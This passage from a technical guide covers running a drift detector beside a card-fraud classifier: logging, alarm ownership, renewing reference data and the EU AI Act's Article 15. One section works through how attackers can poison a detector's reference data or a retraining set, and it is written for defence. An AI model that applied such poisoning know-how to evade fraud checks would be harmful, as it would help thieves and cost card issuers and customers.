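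A drift detector can run beside the classifier because it has to wait for a batch of inputs anyway. Seldon recommends this arrangement for its own serving software. The detector receives the same inputs as the classifier but is not involved in producing the prediction, so the classifier keeps working if the detector fails. The detector writes its alarms to a Kafka topic, a message log that other programs can read.

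The issuer can run the detector on live payments for four weeks before holding any customers' payments because of its alarms. It should expect about 280 false alarms in this time. If it gets 600, the July payments were not representative or the live data are prepared differently.

### Logs and responsibilities

The issuer should log every payment's score, including those below the threshold. Otherwise it can't work out how many alarms a different threshold would have raised, or look up the score of a disputed payment. Each entry should also include the row as the detector received it, the versions of the classifier, detector and reference data, the action taken, and eventually the outcome of any dispute. At one kilobyte per payment, this comes to under four gigabytes a year. Customers and merchants shouldn't see the score, because a thief could use it to test which changes lower it.

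An online drift detector loses its current window if it restarts without its saved state, so the issuer should save that state regularly. The library has supported this since version 0.11.0. Seldon does not guarantee that a detector saved in one version will load in another, so the issuer should also keep the reference data and fitting code. The issuer can then rebuild the detector after an update and check that old payments still receive the same scores.

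Every kind of alarm also needs an owner before it first occurs. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Alarm | Who acts | First step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score between the two thresholds | nobody, automatic | text message to the cardholder | seconds |
| Score above the strict threshold | fraud analyst | hold the payment and call the cardholder | minutes |
| Row breaks a rule of the payment system | engineer on duty | check the data feed | an hour |
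| Number of single-payment alarms doubles | owner of the classifier | look for a new product, a fault or an attack | same day |
| Drift | owner of the classifier | check recent software changes, then label a sample | a few days |

Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore alarms or switch them off. The issuer can check for this by counting how many alarms per week lead to any action. If hardly any do, it should raise the threshold or remove the detector, since ignored alarms cost money without protecting anyone. At the hospital, a cardiologist would take the analyst's place, and a flagged recording would move up the reading list rather than wait for a reply from the patient.

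### Renewing the reference

Each time the classifier is retrained, the detector needs new reference data and a new threshold. For example, once the issuer offers fuel cards and has trained the classifier on them, fuel-card payments should no longer raise an alarm. A drift alarm that turns out to be harmless is another reason to renew the reference data, because the same change would otherwise keep raising alarms and could hide the next change.

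Renewing the reference sample automatically every week would hide slow drift. Suppose the average of a column rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the issuer compares 1,000 payments from this week with 1,000 from last week. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm in about 7% of weeks, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. After a year, the average has moved by about one standard deviation. A test against a fixed reference would have had a 99% chance of detecting the change after ten weeks. The issuer can therefore keep the sample from the classifier's last training as a fixed reference and use a recent sample only to find sudden changes.

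### Data that an attacker can shape

Renewal and retraining also give attackers an opening. NIST calls attacks on training data poisoning, and the reference data of a detector can be poisoned in the same way. Suppose a detector flags amounts more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the issuer regularly recomputes both from recent payments that the detector accepted. Genuine amounts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An attacker supplies a share $q$ of the payments, always just below the current limit $T$. Ignoring the few genuine payments above the limit, the next limit is

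$$T' = qT + 3\sqrt{(1-q)(1+qT^2)}$$

where the first term is the new mean and the root is the new standard deviation. If $q$ is below 10%, repeated renewals bring the limit to

$$T_\infty = \frac{3}{\sqrt{1-10q}}$$

An attacker who makes 1% of the payments raises the limit only from 3 to 3.16. At 5% the limit rises to 4.24, and at 10% or more it rises without bound. No attacker makes 10% of an issuer's payments, but one might make 10% of the payments at a small shop. Setting a separate limit for each merchant therefore makes a detector easier to poison, although it otherwise makes it more precise.

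Retraining the classifier on flagged payments is riskier, because the flagged set is small and an attacker can deliberately add payments to it. Suppose a gang makes 500 odd-looking purchases at a shop it controls, using its own cards. The strict detector flags all of them, the cardholders confirm them, and the analysts correctly label them "legitimate". These purchases would be only 0.05% of a million payments, but they make up 32% of the roughly 1,560 flagged ones. If the issuer retrains on this set, the classifier may learn that such purchases are harmless, and the gang can then repeat them with stolen cards. Checking the labels more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because they were all correct.

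The issuer can reduce this risk by mixing the flagged payments with ordinary ones and weighting them by their share of all traffic. It can also cap the number of training rows from any one merchant or group of new customers. Before a retrained classifier goes live, it should pass a test on a fixed collection of older frauds and on stolen-card versions of the newly added payments. If the issuer keeps the previous classifier ready, it can switch back within minutes. Answers that a detector has corrected automatically shouldn't be used as training labels, because an attacker who can fool the detector would then control the labels.

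### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their working life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article doesn't prescribe a detector or set a minimum TPR or maximum FPR, so a provider can also rely on robust training or on limiting who can submit inputs, if it can show that this is appropriate.

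These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The issuer's classifier is probably not affected, because the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness. A classifier that used the same data to decide who gets a credit card would be high-risk. Software that reads ECGs for diagnosis is usually a medical device, and devices that need certification by an outside body normally count as high-risk from the later date. Most of the duties in Article 15 fall on the provider that sells the software. A hospital that buys an ECG classifier can ask the provider which attacks it tested and at what false alarm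 rate, but one that develops its own may have to answer these questions itself.
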